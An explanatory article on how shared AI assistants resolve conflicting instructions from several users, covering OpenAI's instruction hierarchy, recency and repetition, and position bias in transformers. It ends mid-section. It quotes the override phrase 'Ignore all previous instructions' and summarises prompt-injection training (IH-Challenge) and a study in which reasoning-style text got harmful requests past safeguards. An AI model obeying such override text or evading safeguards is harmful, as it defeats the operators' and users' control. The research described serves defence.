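# How order, recency and persistence decide whose instruction a shared AI assistant follows

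## Shared assistants and conflicting instructions

A shared AI assistant is one AI system that takes instructions from several people or organisations at the same time. It runs on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces the text that should come next. Most products built on such models began as a conversation with one person. In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot that let friends, relatives or co-workers talk to ChatGPT in one conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) gives planning a weekend trip as an example, and says a member could share an invitation link with up to twenty people. The company has since wound the feature down, and nobody has been able to start or join a group chat since July 9, 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. People can still share assistants in other ways. Several colleagues can address the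 same instance of Anthropic's model Claude in the workplace chat program Slack, as TechRadar's *'Bringing Claude Tag into Slack is about making AI multiplayer'* reported, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) describes ChatGPT as a place where people and AI agents can work together.

An assistant's principals are the people and organisations whose instructions it should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. Askell and Carlsmith use the word this way in *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. They name three principals: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Other people's interests can matter without making them principals. If a woman asks an assistant to book a restaurant table for herself and her father, his bad knee is a reason to avoid the stairs, but he has given no instruction.

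Economists have long studied the case of one principal who delegates a task to one agent. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that most work on AI assistants has covered only that case, even where several people take part. An assistant that collects free dates from five colleagues on behalf of one organiser has one principal and five informants. It becomes a multi-principal assistant once a colleague can tell it to cancel the meeting.

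Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it put Claude into team channels. Its *Agent identity in Claude Tag* addresses whose permissions apply "when more than one person is steering." The company concluded that no single choice of person would always be right, and it let administrators define what Claude may do in Slack independently of who is talking to it. These settings determine which files and tools Claude may access, but not which of two permitted requests it carries out.

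### How several people become one text

The model receives a single text, however many people are talking. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, defines a conversation as a list of messages, each with content and a role that identifies the kind of source. The role is "system" for messages that OpenAI adds, "developer" for those from the business that built the application, "user" for the end user's input, "assistant" for the model's replies and "tool" for the output of programs such as a web search. The application sets the role, and the model cannot change it.

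Software then converts the messages into one long sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence, called the context, is everything the model reads before it replies. Even if two people press "send" at the same instant, one message comes after the other, because the format cannot place them side by side. The context may also leave out some of what people wrote. When a ChatGPT conversation grows too long, OpenAI shortens it, favouring the newest and most relevant material, and the user may not know which parts remain. The model may therefore fail to follow an early request because it is no longer in the context.

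Chat roles identify the kind of source a message comes from, but not which person wrote it. The user role is especially broad, and OpenAI also calls it "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". Yang and colleagues describe three ways a chat format can handle users.

| Format | Roles in the conversation | Where a second person's words go |
|---|---|---|
| Single user | System, user, assistant | The format has no place for them |
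| Several users, serialized | System, user, assistant | Into the same user role, with each person's name written in the text |
| Several users, native | System, a separate role for each person, assistant | Into that person's own role |

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models through interfaces that had no separate roles for different end users, so they had to put everyone in one role. They wrote the names in three styles: as a phrase with "says", as a name followed by a colon, and as a pair of XML tags (bracketed markers like those in web pages) around each person's words. All three are ordinary text inside a message. A participant can type a name and a colon as easily as the application can, but can't create a chat role by typing unless the application is badly built.

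In one of OpenAI's programming interfaces, user messages can include a name field alongside the role and content, which labels each participant but doesn't rank them. In a forum post, *Dealing with multiple participants using the Responses API (message.name)*, a developer quoted the documentation's explanation that the field helps the model "to differentiate between participants of the same role". The developer had used it for a group chat, but found that OpenAI's newer interface rejected it as an unknown parameter, and asked how the model was now supposed to tell people apart.

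Yang and colleagues trace the one-user format to training. Developers teach a model to follow instructions using examples that put every instruction in a single user role, then refine it with a reward that reduces human preferences to one number. Neither step distinguishes one person's preferences from another's. This argument is based on the structure of the training data, so it gives a reason to expect problems but doesn't measure them.

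### Conflicts with a ranking and conflicts without one

The usual way to resolve conflicting instructions is an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions by priority. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes the common form, in which system messages outrank user messages, and user messages outrank the output of tools. OpenAI places the developer between system and user. If a travel company, as developer, tells its assistant to sell only refundable tickets, and a customer asks for a cheaper one without a refund, the assistant should follow the company's instruction.

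A hierarchy is one kind of stated priority rule. Such a rule specifies whose instruction the assistant should follow, and it can be published or written into the context. The travel company could add another rule by writing that the account holder decides whenever two travellers disagree.

Without such a line, two travellers who both write in the user role are in an equal-rank conflict, in which no stated rule ranks the instructions by source. OpenAI does say that a later message supersedes an earlier one at the same level, but that ranks messages by time, not by sender. Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026) study a similar case in *Silent Arbitration*. They give a model two opposing personas in one system prompt, for instance a risk-seeking adviser and a risk-averse one, with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. Both demands come from one prompt rather than from two people, but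 the same rule is missing. A researcher studying a conflict between ranks can check whether the model followed the higher source, but in an equal-rank conflict can only record which instruction it followed, because neither is the correct winner.

Giving two people equal priority can leave a conflict between their instructions unresolved. Yang and colleagues model a multi-principal assistant as choosing the permitted action with the highest weighted total, calculated by multiplying the action's value to each person by that person's priority weight and adding the results. The formula takes these weights as given. If two people each have a weight of 1, and each values their own preferred option at 1 and the other's at 0, both options score 1. The formula doesn't break the tie, but an assistant that must act will still choose one option. Yang and colleagues suggest that models without an explicit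 rule may favour assertive wording, roles that speak often, or whichever story dominates the text.

### Ana, Ben and one booking

Ana and Ben share a travel assistant. They have equal standing, and nobody has told the assistant which of them decides. They need two seats on the same train, but Ana asks for the morning train and Ben asks for the evening one. Both trains have the same price and comfort. The application puts the sender's name before each message. The model can receive the transcript in several forms.

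| Version | What the model reads, in order | Difference from "Ana first" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana first | A user message with Ana's request for the morning train, then a user message with Ben's request for the evening train | None |
| Ben first | A user message with Ben's request for the evening train, then a user message with Ana's request for the morning train | The order |
| One message | A single user message that holds Ana's request and, on the next line, Ben's | The boundary between messages |
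| Ben three times | Ana's request, then Ben's request in three successive user messages with the same wording | The number of times Ben asks |

The people, their wishes and their standing are the same in every version, so a rule about people, such as "Ana decides" or "the account holder decides", would give the same booking each time. If the booking changes between versions, something other than a rule about people has decided it. A booking that stays the same doesn't show that the assistant follows such a rule, because an assistant that books the morning train in all four versions may be following a rule that favours Ana or may tend to pick morning trains.

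Comparing "Ana first" with "Ben first" is an order-swap test, which gives the assistant the same instructions in both orders to see whether the order changes which one it follows. A language model can answer the same text differently on different runs, so researchers repeat each trial and compare rates. Suppose the assistant books the morning train in 80 runs out of 100 when Ana comes first, and in 40 out of 100 when Ben does. The average of 60 reflects a modest preference for the morning train, or perhaps for the name Ana. The gap of 40 percentage points comes from order alone. Because it favours whoever wrote first, it is a primacy effect, an advantage for what comes earlier in the context. If the two figures were swapped, it would be a recency effect, an advantage for what comes later.

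Having Ana and Ben trade wishes as well would distinguish a bias towards mornings from a bias towards Ana. Laddha and colleagues do this in their main experiment, where every source carries every option equally often. They also point out that a source normally determines the position of the text, the chat role that carries it and the label that names it. Ana and Ben have the same role, and each keeps the same label throughout, so swapping the order of their instructions changes only position.

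"Ben three times" tests persistence, which means repeating a request or objection without adding new information. The right comparison is with "Ana first", because Ben speaks last in both and only how many times he speaks differs. A comparison with "Ben first" would mix repetition with recency. Persistence can also stretch over several turns, with the assistant replying in between, so it also reads its own earlier answers.

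The pattern of whose instructions win in such tests is the assistant's de facto priority. It may match a stated rule, contradict one, or exist where there is no rule. The conflict between Ana and Ben raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is who should win, which is a question of fairness and authority that testing cannot answer. The best answer may be that neither should win yet and the assistant should ask them. The second is who does win, which tests can measure. The third is disclosure, or whether the assistant tells the people affected that their instructions conflicted and which one it followed. An assistant that books the evening train might mention that Ana had wanted the morning one, so that she can object before they travel, or it might confirm the booking without mentioning her request.

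Lee and colleagues also separate these last two matters. They record whether a reply mentions the conflict, and separately whether it sides with one persona, compromises, answers each side separately or refuses. For the travellers, those outcomes would be one of the two requested trains, a train in between, two itineraries or no booking. The researchers also score how far each reply leans, on a scale from −2 to +2, because a compromise can favour one side, as a train at eleven in the morning would favour Ana over Ben.

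### A change of mind and a disagreement

"The latest instruction wins" is a sensible rule when only one person is giving instructions. Suppose Ana is travelling alone. At nine o'clock she asks for the morning train, and at ten she asks for the evening train instead. The assistant should follow the second request because Ana was entitled to withdraw the first, and because the second is better evidence of what she wants now, since she wrote it knowing what she had asked for before.

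Neither reason applies when the message at ten comes from Ben. He has no authority to withdraw Ana's request, and his preference for the evening is not evidence that hers has changed. He may have written second only because he was slower to pick up his phone.

The case for following the later message is weaker here, though it doesn't always disappear. Ben may write that he and Ana have talked it over, or that the railway has cancelled the morning train. Ana may have read his message and not objected, which could count as consent if the assistant has some reason to think she saw it. In each case, the reason to follow Ben is what he reports or what Ana knows, and that reason would be just as good if his message came first in the context. A group could also explicitly agree that the latest instruction counts. This rule would reward whoever waits longest or writes again, but Ana would at least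 know to write again.

Repetition also changes meaning when people share an assistant. A lone traveller who asks three times probably means that the earlier replies missed the point. When Ben asks three times and Ana asks once, he may care more about the choice than she does, and some people would think that a fair reason to give way to him. But this is weak evidence, because repeating a request takes little effort and Ana could not have known that the number of requests would matter.

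The serialized format makes the two situations hard to distinguish. If the application leaves out the names, the "Ana first" transcript is identical to that of a single traveller who changed her mind, so no model could tell them apart. If it includes them, the only difference is a few characters inside messages that all have the same role. A model that has learned from one-user conversations to let a newer request replace an older one would handle the single traveller correctly, but if it did the same with Ana and Ben, it would mistake Ben's request for a change of mind by Ana.

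## What developers' published rules say about who wins

If the assistant books Ben's evening train and Ana loses her seat, she may ask whether it followed a rule that she could have read beforehand. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI developers around the world have begun to publish "model specs", documents on how they intend their models to behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it publishes its own spec partly because a clear public target helps people tell whether a behaviour is a bug or a feature, and Ana's case is a fair test of whether it does.

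A model spec is good evidence of what a developer has disclosed but weaker evidence of what its models do. OpenAI usually writes its Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead, and it scored its later GPT-5 models in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Spec.

### Conflicts between ranks

OpenAI's Model Spec gives every instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. An instruction in a message takes its level from the message's chat role, while OpenAI assigns a level to each section of the Spec itself. The October 2025 version has five levels, plus a category for text with no authority.

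| Level | Where its instructions come from | What can override them |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Spec only | Nothing in a conversation |
| System | The Spec and OpenAI's system messages | Root |
| Developer | The developer's messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root and system |
| User | End users' messages and some defaults in the Spec | Root, system and developer; users can also lift the defaults explicitly |
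| Guideline | Defaults in the Spec | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text and the model's own earlier replies | Not applicable, unless a higher instruction delegates authority to the text |

OpenAI adopted this order in September 2025, when it renamed the top level from "platform" to "root" and placed it above "system", according to its *Model Release Notes*. Guidelines are the easiest to override. A user who asks for a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing, even without mentioning it.

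To decide which instructions to follow, the model first collects candidates from the Spec and from the plain, unquoted text of system, developer and user messages. If Ben pastes a quoted email in which Ana agrees to the evening train, her words may be useful information, but they have no authority of their own. If Ana typed the same words into the chat, they would count as a user instruction.

The model then discards a candidate for any of three reasons:

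- It conflicts with the wording or the implied intent of an applicable higher-level instruction.
- An instruction in a later message at the same level supersedes it.
- The model suspects that it is a mistake.

Whatever remains is applicable, and the model should try to follow all of it.

A later instruction from a lower level doesn't override one from a higher level. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer sets up a maths tutor that may give hints but not solutions. The student writes "Ignore all previous instructions" and asks for the full working, and the correct response is another hint. The same would apply if the travel company instructed the assistant that the account holder decides. If Ana holds the account, Ben's request would conflict with a higher-level instruction, and the assistant should disregard it however late it arrives. This still depends on the model knowing who wrote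 each message, which is only as reliable as the names in the text.

### Later messages at the same rank

If the company has written no such line, the outcome depends on supersession. Under the October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, a later instruction supersedes an earlier one if it "contradicts it, overrides it, or otherwise makes it irrelevant". Later instructions already took priority in the February 2025 version. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises that version's order within each level as explicit instructions before implicit ones, then later before earlier. When the model can't tell a follow-up question from a change of subject, OpenAI says it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using common-sense cues such as the time between messages.

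Ana and Ben both write at the user level, but she asks for a morning train and he asks for an evening one. Read literally, the rule gives the booking to whoever wrote last. If an order-swap test finds a recency effect between separate user messages, that result matches OpenAI's published rule, so it can't by itself show that the company has a hidden one. A primacy effect would contradict the published rule.

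"Ignore all previous instructions" doesn't override a developer's instructions because the student who writes it has a lower rank. Two users have the same rank, so on the literal reading, the same message from Ben would cancel everything Ana had asked for, including requests that had nothing to do with the train journey.

OpenAI probably doesn't want this. It tells the model to respect the letter and spirit of instructions, and to interpret the Spec according to OpenAI's broader goals. The model should look for conflicts that nobody has pointed out and resolve them by considering the higher-level authority and the overall purpose of the situation. When a user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer, make a safe guess and state its assumptions, or ask. When the source of an instruction is unclear, it should ask for confirmation before taking a potentially costly action.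 OpenAI also lists ticket purchases among the side effects that call for care.

The same document could therefore partly support a model that stopped and asked the two travellers to agree. Most of OpenAI's advice on asking is for a model that doesn't know what one person wants, but Ana and Ben have both been clear, and they want different things. The overall purpose of getting them onto the same train doesn't settle the matter, because either train would achieve it.

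One OpenAI rule comes closer to protecting Ana. Before an assistant acts on its own over several steps, it must share with the user a clear understanding of what it may do, what it may spend and when it must stop for approval. It must keep to that scope unless "the original user or developer" explicitly updates and approves it. Suppose Ana has agreed with the assistant that it will buy two morning tickets for no more than €80. Ben's message would supersede her request under the rule on later messages, but under the scope rule the assistant would need Ana's approval to change the plan, because Ben is not the original user. The scope rule is fairer to Ana here, but it would equally favour Ben if he had set up the task, because it protects whoever made the first agreement with the assistant, regardless of who has the better claim to decide.

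OpenAI handles conflicts between equally ranked instructions differently at the top level. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Root principles all come from one document and have no order of arrival, so "later wins" would make little sense for them. If the same default applied to the travellers, the assistant would book neither train until they agreed. OpenAI doesn't extend it to users, and doing so would be impractical because most people who contradict themselves in a chat have changed their minds and would find it very annoying if the assistant stopped each time.

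Ana can't tell from the published rules whether her lost seat was a bug. Booking Ben's train was consistent with the rule on later messages, but the guidance on intent, side effects and scope supports asking first.

### Two demands in one message, and repeated demands

The supersession rule applies to an instruction in a *later message*. If the travel application puts Ana's line and Ben's line into a single user message, neither instruction is in a later message, so the rule doesn't apply. The model then has only the general guidance on conflicts and possible mistakes. One sign of a mistake, according to OpenAI, is contradictory information that suggests the writer mistyped or misremembered something. A message that asks for both a morning and an evening train looks very much like such a mistake, particularly if the names are missing. The supersession rule also doesn't cover the opposing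 personas that Lee and colleagues placed in one system prompt.

Whether the published "later wins" rule applies to the two travellers can therefore depend on how a programmer chose to send their messages to the assistant. The rule applies if the application forwards each message as it arrives, but not if it waits a few seconds and sends them all together. Ana and Ben would see the same group chat in both cases.

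The number of times someone asks also doesn't matter under the test for applicable instructions. If Ben sends the same request three times after Ana makes hers, his first message supersedes hers and the other two have no further effect. Repeating a request can still help if the other person has replied in the meantime. If Ana answers Ben with "morning, please", her request is now the latest, and Ben has to write again to supersede it. Under a literal reading, they could keep overriding each other until one of them stopped or the assistant made the booking.

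OpenAI tells its models not to let commands, moral appeals or clever arguments in lower-level messages change how they interpret higher-level principles. One of its examples is a warning that thousands of people will die unless the model complies. This rule protects the company's instruction against a persistent customer, but it doesn't protect Ana against a persistent Ben, because they are on the same level.

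OpenAI's wording also leaves a small gap. A higher-level instruction must be applicable before it can override a lower one, but OpenAI doesn't state the same condition for a later message at the same level. Suppose the company allows only refundable tickets, Ana asks for a refundable morning ticket, and Ben then asks for a cheap, non-refundable evening ticket. The company's rule excludes Ben's request. It makes sense for Ana's request to stand, because an instruction the model isn't allowed to follow shouldn't cancel one that it is. But a strictly literal reading could mean that Ben's message had already superseded Ana's, so neither gets a ticket.

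### What the people in the chat can see

A later message supersedes an earlier one only if the two conflict, but ChatGPT also truncates long conversations, which can remove messages that nobody has contradicted. If Ana writes on Monday that she can't travel on Friday, her message could be gone from the context after several hundred more, even if nobody disputes it. As OpenAI acknowledges, she may not know. The advice to treat earlier context as still relevant doesn't help once the software has removed that context. This puts early speakers at a second disadvantage, separate from the rule on later messages, and publishing more rules for the model wouldn't remove it. OpenAI says the Spec describes the model and not the entire product, which also includes features such as memory.

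Under the Spec, the model should be explicit when an instruction is beyond its abilities, but it should typically ignore an instruction that is inapplicable, for instance because a later message has superseded it. The passage doesn't require the model to tell anyone it has done so. The assistant should therefore tell Ben if no evening train exists, but if it drops Ana's request in favour of Ben's, the passage allows it to simply confirm the evening booking. This is sensible for a lone traveller who changed her mind, because she knows what she replaced, but in a shared chat the person whose request was dropped may not know it was replaced.

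OpenAI makes a broader commitment that people using ChatGPT and its other consumer products should have transparency into "the important rules and reasons behind our models' behavior". The company says it provides this mainly through the Spec, and promises further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour in significant ways, for example through system messages. This doesn't settle whether publishing the rules gives someone like Ana adequate notice. The commitment also doesn't bind the travel company, because OpenAI encourages businesses that build on its models to follow the principle but doesn't require it. Users of those businesses' products may not know that a developer message exists.

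### The revision of October 2026

OpenAI updated its Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, then published a broader revision on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand human intentions and values well enough to handle situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should grasp what people actually want, not just follow their words. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values around which the company reorganised the document: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

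That correction is useful when one person has phrased a request badly. It doesn't settle a dispute between Ana and Ben, because a model could understand both of their requests perfectly and still have to choose which one to follow.

OpenAI's rules on rank seem to have changed little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI's change notes also show no sign of a new rule for users who disagree with each other. The notes for the September, October and December 2025 and August 2026 revisions cover authority levels, agents, delegation to tools, mental health and teenagers, among other subjects. The October 2026 note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, adds context, memory, personalisation and oversight. None mentions several users in one conversation.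 The notes are short summaries, so OpenAI could have left out a minor edit on the subject, but it would probably have mentioned a new way of ranking people.

One of the changes that still affect shared assistants is a new subsection on how the model should use past conversations and memories as evidence of what people want. According to Mowshowitz, this material should not override the details of a request or reveal private information, and the model should work it in silently or naturally where it can. So if a saved note says Ana likes mornings but she asks for the evening, the model should follow her request. The harder case is when a note about Ana leads the model to favor her over Ben. If the model uses the note silently, Ben can't know that it counted against him.

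OpenAI also moved its rule on controlling and communicating side effects from the root level to the user level, so a user can explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz was sorry to see this, but reports an assessment by the AI model Opus that the change makes no functional difference, given what users could already do. That may be true for one user, but in a group, Ben could tell the assistant to stop checking and just buy the tickets. He would arguably have waived the check for Ana too, because all users share the same level of authority and the rule can be set aside by any of them.

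In another new passage, by contrast, OpenAI tells the model to help people reflect, but not to treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. An assistant that followed this closely could not book the evening train because it thought Ana would probably give in.

Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and thinks the contrast has, if anything, grown. The constitution leaves more to the model's judgement, so it is harder for an outsider to say that a particular booking breached it. Its three principals are types of party, not named people, and Ana and Ben would both count as users. Anthropic's access settings for Claude in Slack don't resolve the conflict either, since they could allow both bookings.

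The table below applies the October 2025 Model Spec to the conflicts that a shared assistant can face.

| Conflict | Does OpenAI state a rule? | What it means for Ana and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Different ranks | Yes: the higher level wins, whatever the order | A developer's line that the account holder decides would settle the booking |
| Same rank, separate messages | Yes: the later message wins | Whoever writes last gets the train, on a literal reading |
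| Same rank, one message | No specific rule, only general guidance on conflicts and mistakes | The assistant might ask, guess or compromise |
| Two named users | No separate rule in the test for applicable instructions, which ranks levels and not people | The names help the model tell them apart but give neither of them priority |
| Repeated requests | No rule on the number of requests | Ben gains nothing by asking three times in a row, unless Ana writes in between |
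| An early request that truncation has removed | A warning, but no remedy | Ana's request can drop out although nobody contradicted it |

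## Why order and repetition can sway a language model

OpenAI's published rule favours the later of two separate messages, but it doesn't cover two requests in one message and gives no weight to repetition. In those cases, whether the model follows Ana or Ben depends on how it turns text into a reply. Order can matter there because of how the network is built and what developers train it on.

### Attention, with three tokens

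Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. The model represents each token as a long list of numbers, and every layer updates these lists. A step called attention moves information between tokens. For each token, the model gives every token it can draw on a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average of those tokens' content. The weights normally depend on meaning, so "it" can draw heavily on the noun it stands for. A causal mask lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The model predicts the next token from the list at the last token.

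Suppose the context is three tokens long: Ana's request, Ben's request and a final marker, after which the reply begins. Suppose also that each token attends equally to itself and the tokens before it, regardless of meaning. After one layer, Ana's token still contains only her request, Ben's is half hers and half his, and the marker contains a third of each token. In the second layer, the marker averages these three mixtures. Ana's share is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 61%, and Ben's is (0 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3, or 28%. Ana's share is larger because part of her request also reaches the marker through Ben's token, which comes after hers.

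Two other parts of a transformer work against this advantage. A residual connection adds each token's old content to its new content, so the token keeps part of what it had. Position encoding marks where each token is in the sequence, and some forms reduce the weight of distant tokens. The table shows how much of the final marker comes from each traveller.

| Layers | Equal attention | Equal attention, but each token keeps half of its old content | Attention halves with each step back |
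|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ana 33%, Ben 33% | Ana 17%, Ben 17% | Ana 14%, Ben 29% |
| 2 | Ana 61%, Ben 28% | Ana 32%, Ben 24% | Ana 32%, Ben 35% |
| 3 | Ana 79%, Ben 18% | Ana 45%, Ben 25% | Ana 48%, Ben 33% |

The rest is the marker's own content. In the last column, Ben is ahead after two layers and Ana after three, so the same preference for nearby text can favour either of them, depending on the network's depth.

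### What the theory of position bias predicts

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of the result in the first column. In a network with only attention and a causal mask, the first token's share of every token's content approaches 100% as the number of layers grows, whatever the text means. The proof assumes that the weights behind the attention scores stay within a fixed bound, and that the layers together don't magnify the content without limit. Every token the mask permits then gets a weight above zero, so the indirect routes back to the first token keep adding up.

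Wu and colleagues also analyse a position encoding that lowers the attention score by a fixed amount *m* for each token of distance. The most influential token is then about *t*/(e^*m* − 1) tokens back, where *t* is the number of layers after the first. In the last column of the table, e^*m* is 2, so the most influential position moves back one token with each added layer, from the marker to Ben's request and then to Ana's. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), a popular alternative, produces a similar but much weaker decay.

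To test this, the researchers trained small attention-only networks on an artificial retrieval task in which the right answer was equally likely to be at any position. Deeper networks favoured early positions more, and both position encodings reduced that bias. Because the researchers varied the depth and encoding themselves, the experiment tests whether each affects the bias, but the networks were tiny compared with a chat model.

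The theorem can't fully describe real models, because it implies that a very deep network would ignore everything after the first token. Two papers from 2026 address this by including residual connections. In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) calculates how much influence each position has in an untrained network with random weights. Influence follows a lopsided U-shape, high at the start, low in the middle and high again at the last token. Chowdhury found this shape in an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2, and removing RoPE barely changed it. The trained version also had the U-shape, with new spikes where one document ended and another began.

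Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to trained models in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*. They measure how strongly attention changes the existing content in each layer, and use this to predict how much each position influences the next word. In their account, the causal mask gives more influence to early text, while residual connections and encodings that give more weight to nearby tokens give more influence to late text. Across 30 combinations of model and text collection, the average error between predicted and measured influence was 0.09, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match, against 0.62 for the attention-only theory. When they rescaled the attention part of six models, their theory correctly predicted which way early and late influence would shift in all 24 comparisons. This is good evidence that these parts of the network cause position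 bias.

Their theory is also simplified. It averages over many texts and leaves out normalisation and the parts of each layer that process tokens separately. It assumes that the attention of later tokens is, on average, centred further along the text, which was very nearly true in the models they measured.

None of this predicts whose request the assistant will follow. Ana's request could strongly influence a reply that turns it down. Chowdhury doesn't claim that the influence measure tracks accuracy in finding information, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the link to task performance for future work. The travellers' two short messages may also sit side by side near the end of a long context, where a smooth curve would give them almost equal influence. The spike at the last token gives Ben little advantage, because in a chat that token is usually a marker that opens the assistant's turn,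 not his last word.

The theory also does not easily explain the effect of message boundaries. Splitting one message into two adds only a few marker tokens, so the change in position should have little effect. But Laddha and colleagues found that order largely determines which of two conflicting lines a model follows when they share a message, and that the model follows the first line less often when the lines are in separate messages. Training probably accounts for much of this difference, because a network has to learn what a message boundary means.

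### Training on one user at a time

Developers fine-tune a model by making the replies in example conversations more probable. Most of these conversations have only one user. When that user changes her mind, a good reply follows the new request, which fits both the rule "follow the latest message" and the rule "follow the latest message from the same person". The two rules lead to different replies only when a second person joins the conversation, so these examples do little to teach a model the second rule instead of the first.

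This would explain a recency effect between separate messages. It might also explain why the effect is weaker within one message. Someone who changes her mind while typing normally deletes the first version, so if both instructions are still there, she probably means both.

Preference training, the second step in Yang and colleagues' argument, adds a different problem. Developers collect judgements about which of two replies is better and train a reward model to predict them by giving each reply a single score. Suppose 70 of 100 raters prefer a reply that books the evening train to one that asks Ana and Ben to agree first. The booking gets the higher score, and training makes bookings more likely. The score doesn't record why the other 30 disagreed, even if they all imagined themselves in Ana's place.

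A single score may explain why a model has no fair way to weigh Ana's instructions against Ben's, but it doesn't explain why order, rather than something like tone, would decide between them.

Both arguments are plausible, but neither is a test. The closest evidence is another experiment by Wu and colleagues, who trained small networks on data in which the right answer always matched the first or last item. Networks with position encodings then did best at both ends of the sequence and worst in the middle. This pattern didn't appear with training data that had no position bias, or with the other biases they tried. So training data can create a preference for certain positions, at least in a toy network. To test the one-user explanation directly, researchers could train two copies of a chat model, only one of them on conversations in which a second speaker may not overrule the first, and compare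 their order-swap results.

### Training on ranks

OpenAI also trains models on IH-Challenge, a set of tasks in which a lower-ranked message pushes the model to break a higher-ranked instruction (*Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs*, 2026). According to Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues' *IH-Challenge* (2026), each task has a higher-ranked instruction (such as never to reveal a PIN), an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a short program that checks the reply. A second model writes an attack for the slot, tries it on the model in training and revises it. The model in training earns a reward if its reply still satisfies the higher-ranked instruction.

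Fine-tuning GPT-5-Mini in this way raised its average score on 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. Because both scores come from the same model, the gain shows that training can change which rank's instructions the model follows.

A model learns nothing directly about two users from these tasks. Guo and colleagues put the conflicting instruction only in lower-ranked roles, so that the higher-ranked instruction alone determines the right answer. Their formal rule starts with every possible reply and goes through the roles from highest rank to lowest. At each role, it keeps only the replies that meet that role's instructions. If none would remain, the model ignores that role's conflicting instructions. Ana and Ben share the user role, and no reply can meet both their requests, because one wants them both on only the morning train and the other wants them both on only the evening train. Taken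 literally, the rule would therefore have the model ignore both requests.

The same paper does include a rule for equal ranks, in the prompt for a second model that checks finished replies. Under this rule, the later of two conflicting instructions with the same authority supersedes the earlier. This matches OpenAI's Model Spec, but it is an instruction to a monitor, not a training task.

Even for conflicts between ranks, the training didn't help equally: the score for system against user rose from 0.84 to 0.95, while the score for system against developer stayed at 0.86. The training might still affect equal-rank conflicts indirectly. In the examples that Guo and colleagues print, the higher-ranked message comes first, so a model could do well by favouring whatever comes first. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) found a similar shortcut in models fine-tuned to distinguish roles, which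 treated only the text closest to the beginning as privileged. If models learned such a habit from IH-Challenge, they would favour Ana, contrary to OpenAI's rule that the later message wins. This is a conjecture, and the tasks' varied design may prevent it.

Other developers of hierarchy training have also focused on ranks. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) describes earlier training sets built around lower-priority requests or conflicts between system and user, and its own set also uses system and user messages.

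### How models represent the source of an instruction

A model can follow a rule about people only if its internal numbers contain information about who wrote what. Researchers look for it with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from those numbers. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) placed identical passages inside different role tags and trained probes to identify the tag. When they then put real user messages inside tool tags, the probes for four models still assigned the text a 76–88% probability of belonging to the user role. The models had inferred the role largely from style.

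The researchers also tested the effect of style by writing fake passages of reasoning that imitated a model's own. These passages got harmful requests past the model's safeguards 61% of the time. When the researchers reworded them to remove the characteristic style but keep the argument, the success rate fell to 10%.

Position had a similar effect on the probe readings in one model, gpt-oss-20b. Text at the very start registered as system text even without a tag, while a real system message placed 100 tokens later barely registered as one. This suggests an early message might gain some of the authority of a system message. In most products, though, the developer's instructions come before anything users write, so neither Ana's nor Ben's messages would come early enough to benefit much.

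In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's internal state shows which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. They used 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as replying in JSON (a data format) or in plain prose, with one demand in the system message and the other in the user's. Llama-3.1-8B followed the system message in only 10% of these conflicts. A probe applied at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, predicted with 97% accuracy which side the model would follow. A classifier given only the type of conflict, the wording style and which side made which demand reached 80%.

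They then added a fixed pattern to the model's internal numbers while it was writing. In a subset of four conflicts, this raised the rate at which the model followed the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. This shows that the internal state helps cause the outcome, although only in one model and for simple demands about form. A different pattern, the one that best separated the two outcomes, raised the rate to only 15.6%. A probe can therefore detect a signal that has little effect on the reply, so the position result in gpt-oss-20b should be treated with caution.

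*Hidden Commitment* (2026) applies similar methods to conflicting documents. It uses steering (changing internal numbers in this way) to test whether a model's choice of source and its disclosure of the conflict are separate internal states. If the same separation holds for instructions, a model could choose Ben's train without that choice prompting it to tell Ana about the conflict.

These studies concern roles and documents. They don't establish whether a model can tell Ana and Ben apart when both write in the user role, or whether it uses that distinction to decide whose instruction to follow.

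### Repeating an assertion without limit

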